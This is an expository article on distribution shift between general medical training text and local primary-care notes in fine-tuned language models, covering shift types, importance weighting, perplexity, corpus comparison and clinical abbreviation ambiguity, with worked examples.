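# Distribution shift between general medical text and local clinical practice in fine-tuned language models

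## What medical language models are trained on, and what a local practice looks like

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers have adapted these models to answer patients' questions, summarise medical records, suggest diagnoses and assign codes. The models are trained on the medical text developers could obtain, mostly journal articles, exam questions, dialogues from health websites and notes from a few American hospitals. A clinic that adopts one has its own patients, abbreviations, and habits of asking questions and keeping records. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Statisticians classify it by whether the inputs, the outcomes or the right answers for a given input have changed.

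The mismatch matters most in primary care, the general practices and family clinics where patients usually go first with a health problem, because so little of the training text comes from there.

### How developers train a medical model

Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions, so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. For example, after "the doctor prescribed a course of", the model should learn to give "antibiotics" a higher probability than an unrelated word. Nobody has to label the text, so the corpus can be enormous, and the model's predictions reflect the text in the corpus.

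Continued pretraining is the same guessing exercise on new text. A developer might train a finished general model on several million medical abstracts or a clinic's old notes, still with no questions or answers attached. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) observe in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* that researchers have studied continued pretraining less than fine-tuning, the usual way to make a medical model.

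Fine-tuning uses examples of the task itself, such as a question with the answer the model should give, or a note with the right diagnosis code. In *ChatDoctor*, for example, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) started from LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had pretrained on a trillion tokens from public sources such as Common Crawl, a scrape of the web. They fine-tuned it on 52,000 general instructions so that it could hold a conversation, and then on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. The medical stage took three hours on six graphics processors. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so a hospital or a university group can attempt it.

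### How researchers test one

Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the source that supplied the training data, while external validation uses data from somewhere else. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2023) did both in *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes*, using data from general practices in the Netherlands. They used older, simpler methods than language models (logistic regression and decision-tree methods working largely from word counts). For each prediction task, they trained on 75% of the patients from practices using one brand of record software and tested on the other 25%. They then tested the same models on practices using a different brand. External performance was mostly comparable to internal performance or lower. The external test was fairly easy, since the country, language and health system stayed the same.

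Two scores recur in this literature. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 notes in a set mention a penicillin allergy, and a model flags 40 notes, 30 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.50, and F1 is 0.60.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *An Order-Sensitive Hierarchical Neural Model for Early Lung Cancer Detection*, Vagliano, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent neural network, a design older than today's large language models, on notes from 49 Dutch general practices to identify patients who would be diagnosed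 with lung cancer at least five months later. In internal validation on held-out patients from the same practices, the text-only version reached an AUROC of 0.908.

Despite the high AUROC, the model's F1 was only about 0.04, because just 0.39% of the patients had lung cancer. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 85% of the cancers, but only 2% of its flags were correct. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common the disease is, which matters whenever a model moves from a hospital, where serious disease is common, to a practice where it is not.

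### The general medical corpora

Journal text is by far the largest source of training data for medical language models. Much of it comes from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, and its full-text archive PubMed Central. It is edited prose that researchers write for other researchers. HC4, a pretraining corpus that Maslenkova and colleagues assembled in Abu Dhabi, holds 89 billion tokens, all in English because the team filtered out other languages. Scholarly articles and abstracts make up more than 99% of it. Clinical guidelines, the part closest to what a doctor should do in practice, account for 9,377 documents and about 0.03% of the tokens. The list of sources includes no patient notes, so a model trained on HC4 may never have seen a doctor's note about a wheezing child, though it has seen asthma discussed as a research subject many thousands of times.

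Exam questions are the second familiar source, used for fine-tuning and even more for testing. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA from professional board exams, with 12,723 questions in English from the US licensing exam, 34,251 in simplified Chinese from mainland China and 14,123 in traditional Chinese from Taiwan. Often only the US part is used, as in *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical benchmarks. *MedMCQA* (2022) is larger, with 194,000 questions from medical entrance exams across 21 subjects.

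Examiners do much of the clinical work when they write these questions. They choose the relevant findings, put them into full sentences and make sure that one of four options is right. A patient with three vague complaints and no clear diagnosis would make a bad exam question. The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview, which is no longer a recent model, had reached 96% by the time of *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), so current models do not lack exam knowledge.

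Most researchers who need real clinical notes use MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the current text collection, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports, all from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A discharge summary is a long narrative that hospital staff write at the end of a stay, partly for whoever takes over the patient's care. It explains why the patient came in, what happened on the ward and what should happen next. In general the collection includes only notes from within a year of an emergency visit or hospital stay, so a person who only ever sees a family doctor does not appear. The database also excludes patients who were under 18 at their first visit, according to Brown University's *MIMIC-IV* guide. Three underscores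 replace every name and other identifier to protect patients, which makes the text look slightly different from notes in live use.

Other datasets add expert labels to notes, mostly from US hospitals. The i2b2 challenges, and n2c2 after them, were shared competitions in which teams received notes with the drugs, diagnoses or relations between them already marked, and tried to reproduce the marks by machine. In *emrQA*, Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) turned the i2b2 labels into more than 400,000 pairs of questions and supporting evidence by filling in templates rather than asking doctors what they wanted to know. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (2020) checked a sample of 100 pairs by hand and found incomplete answers and broken sentences. The i2b2 annotators had marked individual words, but emrQA took the whole line around each mark, regardless of where the line broke. In one case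 the answer lost the words "Clindamycin was changed to" and included an irrelevant remark about the patient's temperature at discharge. The questions in these datasets are about what a hospital note contains, not what a doctor would ask while seeing a patient.

The HealthCareMagic dialogues come closest to everyday complaints described in ordinary words. Li and colleagues used about 100,000 of these exchanges for ChatDoctor, taken from a website where doctors answer written questions from the public. They chose real dialogues over synthetic ones because patients describe symptoms casually, while invented patients tend to be too specific. However, they dropped very short conversations, removed replies that contained errors, and ran a grammar checker over the text, which removed some of the misspellings and half-finished phrases common in messages to a clinic. They do not state which country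 the doctors or patients lived in, although the right advice depends on it. The doctors also could not listen to a patient's chest or look up last year's blood test, as a doctor in a local practice could.

ChatDoctor's test set came from a second website, iCliniq. This makes it an external test of a kind, but the training and test data both came from web forums. ChatDoctor scored 0.845 and the early-2023 version of ChatGPT scored 0.841 on a version of F1 that measures how closely the wording of a reply resembles the doctor's. The difference is statistically significant but very small, and resemblance to one doctor's wording is a weak guide to whether the advice was safe.

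### A general practitioner's record

Some of the best measurements of primary-care text come from Dutch practices. The general practitioner, or occasionally a practice nurse, writes the note, usually while the patient is still there. Vagliano and colleagues describe the standard layout, called SOEP, in which S is what the patient reports, O is what the doctor observes, E is the evaluation, and P is the plan. An invented example is "S cough 4d, no fever. O lungs clear. E URTI. P wait", where URTI is an upper respiratory tract infection.

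That note is twelve words long, which is about usual. Seinen and colleagues studied adults with newly diagnosed asthma, and the median patient in the larger group of practices had 28 notes in a year, totaling 318 words. That is roughly eleven words a note, in sentences of five words. The notes are often full of abbreviations, spelling errors and short forms, and the researchers say MIMIC's hospital notes are easier to interpret.

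For *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC*, Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2025) prepared 270,033 of the Boston discharge summaries for training. The summaries still averaged 2,267 tokens after the team removed the section on the hospital course. That is about 1,700 words at the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens, so an average discharge summary is as long as five years of an asthma patient's notes.

The Dutch records show the same contrast. For patients who had recently left hospital, the median year of records contained about 2,200 words, roughly seven times the figure for asthma patients, mainly because the hospital and practice had exchanged more letters. Sentences were also longer, at eight words rather than five. A developer who samples a practice's files by volume of text, without separating document types, may therefore collect a lot of hospital writing.

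Local notes differ from the general corpora in content as well as length. General practitioners work from symptoms towards a list of possible diagnoses, often without reaching a definite one, and have to consider several body systems and the patient's circumstances at once. The International Classification of Primary Care, which Dutch practices use for coding, reflects this by including symptoms such as cough, tiredness and reduced appetite as well as diseases. Even so, Vagliano and colleagues point out that doctors tend to code diagnoses and leave symptoms to the free text. Much of the early information is therefore in the short, badly spelled free text, which is also the part of the record least like the general corpora.

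### How much of the evidence comes from such places

Reviews of the field report similar findings, though none of their figures counts primary care separately. In *Clinical Text Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found 192 clinical text datasets whose creators described them as public, but obtained only 91 when they applied for access. The available datasets covered 14 countries and nine languages. None came from Africa or Oceania, and intensive care was the most common clinical setting.

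Research concentrates on settings where data is available. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 review of 30 studies, found that 63% used US data and 50% used intensive care data; it does not name general practice among the departments covered. In *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, a 2026 review of automated diagnosis coding, 83.3% of studies used inpatient records and 12.5% used outpatient records. The outpatient share is the closest available proxy for primary care, but it overstates primary care's share because hospital specialists also run outpatient clinics. *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models*, a 2022 review, found that a third of studies relied on MIMIC or i2b2 data and almost 90% used English text.

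Many evaluations of medical language models use no real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 of them (23%) used data from real patients, while 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Of the 89 studies covered by *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* (2025), 88 tested models in English, and ophthalmology was the specialty examined most often.

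One exception is *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 507 scenarios from Kenyan primary care, although a written scenario is still tidier than a patient record.

GPBench shows how hard the gap is to close, even for people trying to close it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it to test models on the work of a general practitioner, and describe it in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*. A panel of ten professors of general medicine and two informatics specialists agreed on a list of competencies, from history-taking to referral. The team then gathered 3,661 multiple-choice questions, largely from two existing Chinese question banks, and 70 real outpatient records. They used the records both as written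 cases for the model to diagnose and treat and as scripts for a simulated patient, whom the model could question for up to ten rounds.

The ten models, from the GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 generation and since superseded, did much worse at taking a patient's history than at answering multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 83 out of 100 on the multiple-choice questions but has no history-taking score because it failed to follow the instructions. The best history-taking score was 55, from o1-preview. An exam-style test alone would not have shown this weakness.

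But the 70 records came from two medical centres, which Li and colleagues describe as Tertiary A-grade hospitals, the top tier of the Chinese system. They picked three or four cases for each of eight chronic diseases and ten symptoms, so the mix of cases doesn't reflect how often general practitioners see each condition. The graders counted 18 of the 70 cases as involving acute or critical illness. One case filed under high blood lipids was severe acute pancreatitis, for which the expected treatment included somatostatin, a hospital drug. Another patient had stage 5 kidney disease. A general practitioner may see such patients, but they would not make up a quarter of the caseload. GPBench measures general-practice skills on hospital patients, so a good score would not show how well a model handles everyday complaints such as coughs, sore backs and tiredness.

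Vagliano and colleagues warn that their lung cancer model may not generalize to other countries, because countries differ in what words mean, how patients present and how doctors record what they hear. General corpora differ from a local practice in much the same ways. The most visible difference is terminology, which includes the clinic's abbreviations, drug names, codes and languages. Consultation style covers how patients tell their story, how the doctor draws it out, and how much of it the doctor writes down. Patient population is the least visible in any single note, since it concerns which illnesses the clinic sees, how often and in whom, and what treatments it has available.

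## Types of distribution shift and how to measure them

Different kinds of differences between a clinic's text and the general corpora need different corrections. A developer can correct for some using only old local notes, but others require someone who knows the clinic to supply the right answers. Statisticians tell them apart by asking which probabilities have changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

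Let x be a piece of text, such as a note, and y the right answer for it, such as a diagnosis. The joint distribution p(x,y) is the probability of meeting that text together with that answer, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

The joint probability of a text x and an answer y can be written as p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is how common the text is and p(y|x) is how probable the answer is given the text. It can also be written as p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) is how common the answer is and p(x|y) is how probable the text is among cases with that answer. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines the main types of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

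Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose a model is trained to detect penicillin allergies, mostly from discharge summaries, and is then used in a clinic where clinicians usually write terse notes such as "pen allergic, rash". Such notes were rare in the training data, but the phrase has the same meaning in both settings.

Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of pneumonia, which can be more common in one setting than in another while white blood cell counts among patients who have it remain comparable.

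Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes. Butler and colleagues point out that COVID-19 had no specific ICD-10 code until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The correct code for the same note could therefore differ between March and May. Two practices can likewise correctly choose different antibiotics for the same description of a urinary infection because their local guidelines differ.

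Label shift also changes p(y|x), since a cough is less likely to mean pneumonia where pneumonia is rare. This change follows entirely from the new label frequencies, so a developer who knows them can calculate it. The change in p(y|x) under concept shift can't be calculated from label frequencies.

### What unlabelled local notes can and cannot correct

Covariate shift involves only the text, so unlabelled local text is enough to correct for it, within limits that come up below. Less obviously, unlabelled text can also be enough for label shift. Suppose tests on the general data show that a model flags 90% of notes from patients with pneumonia and 10% of the rest. On the clinic's unlabelled notes it flags 18%. If π is the share of local notes with pneumonia, then

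0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18

and π is 10%. Nobody had to diagnose a single local patient, and the developer can now rescale the model's probabilities to suit.

The calculation assumes that the 90% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate carry over to the clinic, which they may not. Butler and colleagues note that patients in hospital tend to be sicker, often after a general practitioner has filtered them, while patients in primary care are earlier in the course of their disease. If the model catches only 60% of these milder pneumonias, the same 18% flag rate implies that 16% of the notes involve pneumonia, rather than the estimated 10%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that estimating frequencies is generally harder under covariate or concept shift and often requires further assumptions.

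Measuring concept shift requires local labels, or at least the local guideline. Even a hundred thousand unlabelled notes about urinary infections would not show which antibiotic the practice should prescribe.

Unlabelled text also can't show which kind of shift has happened. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that the new labels can't be meaningfully predicted without some assumption about the nature of the shift. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several factors usually change at once. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data look different and apply the standard correction for covariate shift, but the model barely improves. The cause is that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be recalibrated.

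Having some local labels makes it easier to identify the type of shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents statistical tests that divide a fall in accuracy between covariate shift and a change in the outcomes. One experiment used a classifier of toxic online comments rather than medical text. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3% on comments that mentioned women, but it fell further in a subgroup of those comments. The tests attributed the larger fall to covariate shift and found no evidence of a change in the outcomes.

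### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to work by Shimodaira in 2000. It estimates how a model will do locally from general data alone. Let L(x,y) be 1 if the model gets a note wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The local error rate is an average over local notes:

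local error = Σ p_local(x) × p(y|x) × L(x,y)

The developer has no local answers, so cannot compute this directly. But multiplying and dividing by p_general(x) leaves the total unchanged:

local error = Σ p_general(x) × p(y|x) × [p_local(x) / p_general(x)] × L(x,y)

The first two factors now describe the general data, for which answers exist. The local error is the average error on the general data, with each note weighted by w(x) = p_local(x) / p_general(x). The derivation uses the same p(y|x) for both places, which is the covariate shift assumption, so the result is wrong if the right answers for the same note differ locally.

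Take an invented model whose training data are mostly long hospital notes. The local clinic has the opposite mix.

| Type of note | Share of general data | Share of local data | Model's error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hospital note | 90% | 10% | 5% | 0.11 |
| Short GP note | 10% | 90% | 25% | 9 |

The average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7% on general data and 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25% = 23% at the clinic. The model is no worse at either kind of note, but the clinic has more of the kind with the higher error rate. Weighting the two kinds of general notes by 0.11 and 9 respectively gives the same 23% without any local labels.

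The price is precision. Statisticians express it as the effective sample size, which *P3O* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines as the number of examples drawn directly from the target distribution that would give an equally good estimate. The usual formula is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Out of 1,000 training notes, 900 have a weight of 1/9 and 100 short notes have a weight of 9. The weights add up to 1,000, and the short notes account for 900 of that. The squared weights add up to about 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 8,111, or about 123.

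Raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 can steady the estimate. With a power of one half, the weights become 1/3 and 3, and the effective sample size rises to 360. But the estimated error, after dividing by the total weight, is 15%, halfway between the naive figure and the right one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that the best power depends on things the developer does not know, including how severe the shift is. Capping the largest weights, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) discusses, involves a similar trade-off between steadiness and bias.

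Developers can also apply the weights during training, so that a mistake on a short note counts 81 times as much as one on a long note. This has a limited effect in large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the weights influenced a network early in training, but that the effect faded if the network could separate the training examples correctly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a consistent result on small photographs. Clinical notes may not behave exactly like photographs, but these results suggest that weighting works better for estimating a model's local error than for reducing it.

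### When local note types are missing from the training data

If the general corpus contains no short GP notes, p_general(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined, so reweighting cannot make up for their absence. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) formally states the requirement that everything that can occur in the target data must have at least some minimum probability in the source data. A corpus of journal articles does not meet this requirement for a practice's notes, and the Boston hospital notes in MIMIC meet it poorly.

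Having almost no examples is in a way worse than having none, because the method still returns an estimate. Suppose only two of the 1,000 training notes are short. Each gets a weight of 450, and the effective sample size drops to about 2.5. The estimated local error is then 0.5% if the model happens to get both notes right and 90.5% if it gets both wrong.

*Mandoline* (2021) demonstrates the problem on synthetic data in which every target example, but very few source examples, had an irrelevant feature. When the feature was rare enough in the source, the weighted estimate was less accurate than the uncorrected one. A footer that the practice's software prints on every note could have the same effect.

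Weighting is even harder with real notes, because almost every note is unique and nobody can look up its probability. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) lists a general limit of weighting, which is that measuring whether two distributions align gets harder as the data have more dimensions. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends first selecting a smaller set of features, which can raise the effective sample size. For notes, these features might be length, document type and the patient's age.

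### Comparing two collections of text

The easiest way to measure how far the local text is from the training text is to count words. *To Share or not to Share* (2021) defines target vocabulary overlap as the percentage of distinct words in the target corpus that also occur in the source. If a practice's notes contain 8,000 distinct words and 6,000 of them appear in the general corpus, the overlap is 75%. The direction of the comparison matters because a large set of journal articles contains many words that no general practitioner writes.

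*Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021) tested whether measures like this one could predict the best pretraining corpus for models that find biomedical terms in text. For one set of disease names, the ranking of six corpora by vocabulary coverage correlated at 0.71 with their ranking by model results. PubMed came first in both, and Wikipedia came second, ahead of MIMIC. Unlike the other measures, Jaccard similarity (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both corpora) did not predict the results, probably because it penalises large corpora.

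A finer method compares how often each word occurs. *Generalizing machine learning models from clinical free text* used one such measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, to sort 44 institutions into five clusters by the wording of their anaesthesia records. In *Domain Divergences* (2020), simple frequency measures were strong baselines for predicting how much accuracy a model would lose in a new domain, but for finding names in text, the best measure of any kind had a correlation of only 0.495 with the loss in accuracy. Word counts also don't distinguish between meanings, so "cold" counts as the same word in "has a cold" and "cold hands".

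Embeddings address that weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The developer averages the embeddings of each corpus and measures the distance between the averages. A distance of 0.3, for example, is hard to interpret on its own, so *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses distances between known corpora for comparison. It shows that the drift within one web corpus over the years can be as large as the distance between two different corpora. A clinic could make similar comparisons using last year's notes or those of a neighbouring practice. It should use the same embedding model for every comparison, because the choice of model can change the result. In *SMI* (2026), a study of records from many hospitals, the measured gap between the same hospitals was consistently smaller with the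 study's own method of encoding patients than with BioBERT, an older biomedical language model.

Similarity to the training data can also indicate whether a model will handle a single note correctly. *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* examined models that read notes about seizures, a narrower task than those in general practice. On three of four similarity measures, the notes the models handled correctly were closer to the training notes than the ones they got wrong.

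The most direct test is to mix the two corpora and train a classifier to predict which one each note came from. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* applies this test to patient characteristics from pairs of hospitals and measures shift by the classifier's AUROC. In the invented example above, a classifier given only whether a note was long or short would reach an AUROC of 0.90.

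The classifier also solves the problem of computing weights without knowing p(x):

w(x) = [P(local | x) / P(general | x)] × (number of general notes / number of local notes)

If each source contributes the same number of notes, a short note in the example has a 90% chance of being local, so its weight is again 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

However, a classifier will use any difference it can find. It could identify Boston notes almost perfectly from the underscores that replace names in MIMIC, but those underscores have almost no bearing on whether a model will misread a local patient's symptoms. It makes sense to remove such marks first. Real differences can be harmless too. *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* describes a model trained on notes from a health system's main campus that had no significant loss of performance at its satellite hospitals,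 although those hospitals performed many more coronary bypasses and fewer valve operations. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), which concerns images of tissue, explains that a shift does harm when it pushes cases towards the boundary between one answer and another.

### Perplexity and the two New York University studies

Perplexity uses the language model itself as the measuring instrument. For a text of n tokens it is

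perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Like vocabulary overlap, perplexity depends on the direction of the comparison. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) compared notes from King's College Hospital in London with MIMIC notes from Boston. A model trained on the London notes predicted the Boston notes modestly well, but one trained on the Boston notes predicted the London notes poorly. The researchers attribute the poor result to the outpatient notes and patient letters in the London data, which are unlike MIMIC's intensive care notes. This suggests that a model trained on MIMIC may also predict primary care text poorly, since most of that text is outpatient.

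Whether low perplexity means good performance is a separate matter. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, studied four hospitals in one New York health system. Their model was a BERT with 109 million parameters, an older and much smaller design than today's chatbots, which had been through pretraining on notes from all four. They fine-tuned it to predict from an admission note whether the patient would be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. They also measured the perplexity of the notes by hiding each token in turn and having the model guess it. The results on later notes from new patients were these:

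| Hospital | Median perplexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.07 | 74.6% |
| 2 | 3.01 | 73.0% |
| 3 | 2.97 | 69.9% |
| 4 | 3.01 | 51.2% |

The model had the same perplexity at Hospitals 2 and 4, but it was useful at one and close to guessing at the other. On notes from the same period as the training data, Hospital 4 had the lowest perplexity of all the hospitals, 2.14.

The other study seems to show the opposite. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their model, Lang1, with two general Llama models on hospital tasks such as predicting readmission. They had pretrained Lang1 on an equal mix of web text and notes from the same health system. Lower perplexity was associated with better performance after fine-tuning, especially with few fine-tuning examples. They suggest using perplexity as a rough guide for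 choosing a model.

Both findings can hold because the studies compared different things. Rahman and colleagues tested one model across hospitals, while Jiang and colleagues compared different models on the same tasks. A model with lower perplexity on clinical notes may well be a better starting point, even if its perplexity does not predict which hospital it will fail at.

The two studies also measured perplexity on different text. Rahman and colleagues used only the note, so their figure reflects only p(x). Predicting readmission depends on p(y|x). A model can predict every word of an admission note and still fail to predict whether the patient will return. In an earlier version of the Lang1 paper, Jiang, Oermann and Chen (2025) say they used question-answer pairs. Because that text included the right answer, the score could reflect some information about p(y|x).

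It is unclear how much the answers affect the reported perplexity. If it was averaged over every token, a one-letter answer after a long note would hardly change it. Lang1 also had both the lowest perplexity and the most relevant pretraining, so perplexity may only be a proxy for relevant pretraining. In addition, the Llama 3.2 model splits text into different tokens from the other two models, which makes perplexity per token hard to compare. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) avoids this problem in its measure of shift by comparing each model only with related models that use the same tokens. A clinic can reasonably use perplexity on local examples to shortlist models, but this cannot replace checking the answers.

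### Shift in what users ask

Patients' messages and doctors' questions to a chatbot vary, as notes do. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies such variation in WildChat, a collection of real requests to OpenAI's models. The requests are general, not medical. The paper splits the English prompts by date, by place and by type of user (how early people had started and how much they wrote), which gives 192 pairings of training prompts with test prompts from a different group.

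The main measure of the shift was MAUVE, a score based on embeddings that runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that two sets of text are alike. Random samples of prompts scored 0.96 against each other. The average was 0.61 between types of user, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places.

The researchers then fine-tuned three open models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5). For each pairing, they trained one copy on the mismatched prompts and another, the "oracle", on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o judged which copy answered better. The mismatched copy lost 44% of the comparisons when the prompts differed in time, 87% when they differed in type of user and 88% when they differed in place. The paper's headline figure of a 73% average loss is the average share of comparisons that the mismatched copy lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy.

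Within the comparisons over time, longer gaps went with lower MAUVE scores and more losses. This pattern did not hold across the three kinds of shift: periods differed slightly more than types of user, yet caused half as many losses. The study design may partly explain this, because in the comparisons over time the oracle's training data included the earlier months that the mismatched copy had also learned from, so the two models had more in common.

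Perplexity also performed poorly here. It stayed close to the random baseline, and by that measure different types of user were slightly more alike than random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity. They also read a sample of the prompts and found one from Paris in French, although they had filtered for English, so part of the gap between places may be due to language.

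## Terminology: abbreviations, drug names, codes and languages

A model can misread a clinic's terms because they are rare elsewhere, or because they are common terms that usually mean something different at that clinic. The second kind of error is harder to catch because the answer may still be fluent and medically sensible. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (Hier, Carrithers and colleagues, 2025) gives "MS" as an example of a dangerous abbreviation, because it can stand for mental status, morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis.

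### How a model interprets "MS"

Suppose a nurse writes "MS unchanged" about a patient with dementia, meaning mental status. "MS" can also stand for morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis. The software first splits the note into tokens. "MS" is common enough to be a single token in many models, while a rarer string such as "AVSS" may be split into fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Each token starts with the same embedding wherever it appears, so the initial embedding of "MS" doesn't distinguish between its meanings.

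The model then passes the embeddings through a series of layers, which adjust the numbers for each token using the other tokens in the note. The numbers for "MS" move towards those typical of a drug if "10 mg" is nearby, and towards those typical of the disease if the note mentions lesions on a brain scan. The model learned these adjustments from the contexts in which "MS" appeared in its training data.

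When the context is thin, the most frequent training sense tends to win. Say that "MS" means multiple sclerosis in 90% of its uses in the training text and mental status in 9%. Say also that "unchanged" follows it in 4% of the multiple sclerosis uses and 20% of the mental status uses. Multiplying the two figures gives the relative probability of each reading:

multiple sclerosis: 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036

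mental status: 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018

The model should rate multiple sclerosis as twice as probable as mental status, even though "unchanged" is five times as likely to appear with mental status. In a practice where 80% of uses mean mental status and 20% mean multiple sclerosis, the products become 0.16 for mental status and 0.008 for multiple sclerosis, so mental status is 20 times as probable. A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, but training rewards predictions that come close to its result. This is label shift, because the senses differ in frequency between the two settings while doctors use each sense in the same way.

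Hier and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic at the University of Illinois. It expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note, and the expansions averaged 4.74 out of 5 for quality, although GPT-4 was one of the two raters. "MS" was easy to interpret in this clinic because most of the patients had multiple sclerosis and the prompt gave that expansion as an example. The notes were also long, averaging about 6,400 characters, or roughly a thousand words, because the researchers had left out short ones. They warn that a model can't resolve an ambiguous abbreviation when the context is unclear or incomplete, which is a more serious problem in a Dutch general practitioner's note of eleven words.

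### Abbreviations that are rare outside clinics

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested whether models do better on abbreviations they have seen more often. They searched open pretraining corpora for documents containing both an abbreviation and its expansion. GPT-4o checked samples of the results, because "CA" may mean California even on a page that mentions cancer. They also asked models to expand acronyms in snippets of clinical notes. The correlation between an acronym's estimated count and a model's accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models.

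Abbreviations that are common in clinical notes are often rare online. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in MIMIC's discharge notes. Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, use it in that sense, and they found none in two other corpora. Every model they tested failed on it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 100 pieces of jargon, the correlation between frequency in MIMIC and frequency in Dolma was 0.15, too low to distinguish from zero.

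Those 100 terms make up MedLingo, a test that gives the model very little context. Flan T5, an older open model, expanded 38% of the terms correctly, compared with 83% for Llama 3.3 70B and 96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models are now out of date, and current ones probably do at least as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But MedLingo covers the jargon of a single American hospital, most of which is on the web, whereas an abbreviation that three doctors in one practice invented may not be.

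Easier tests can hide a model's difficulty with abbreviations. Jia and colleagues point out that a model can score well on multiple-choice acronym tests by always choosing the most common expansion. Some snippets also contain the answer, for example by spelling out "enterocutaneous fistula" before mentioning an "EC fistula".

The training text affects which meaning of an abbreviation a model learns. In a sample of Dolma documents, 92% of those that used "BM" for bone marrow were research publications, while 56% of those that used it for breast milk were posts on patient forums. A model trained mostly on journal articles will therefore tend to interpret "BM" as bone marrow, but a British nurse who writes "BM 6.2" means a finger-prick blood sugar reading.

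*Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives* directly tested how well a neural network trained on scientific abstracts could interpret acronyms in clinical notes. The network's F1 was 0.95 on abstracts and 0.74 on 2,609 knee radiology reports from MIMIC. The two tasks were not identical, because on the reports the network also had to work with acronyms and candidate meanings that software had extracted from the text.

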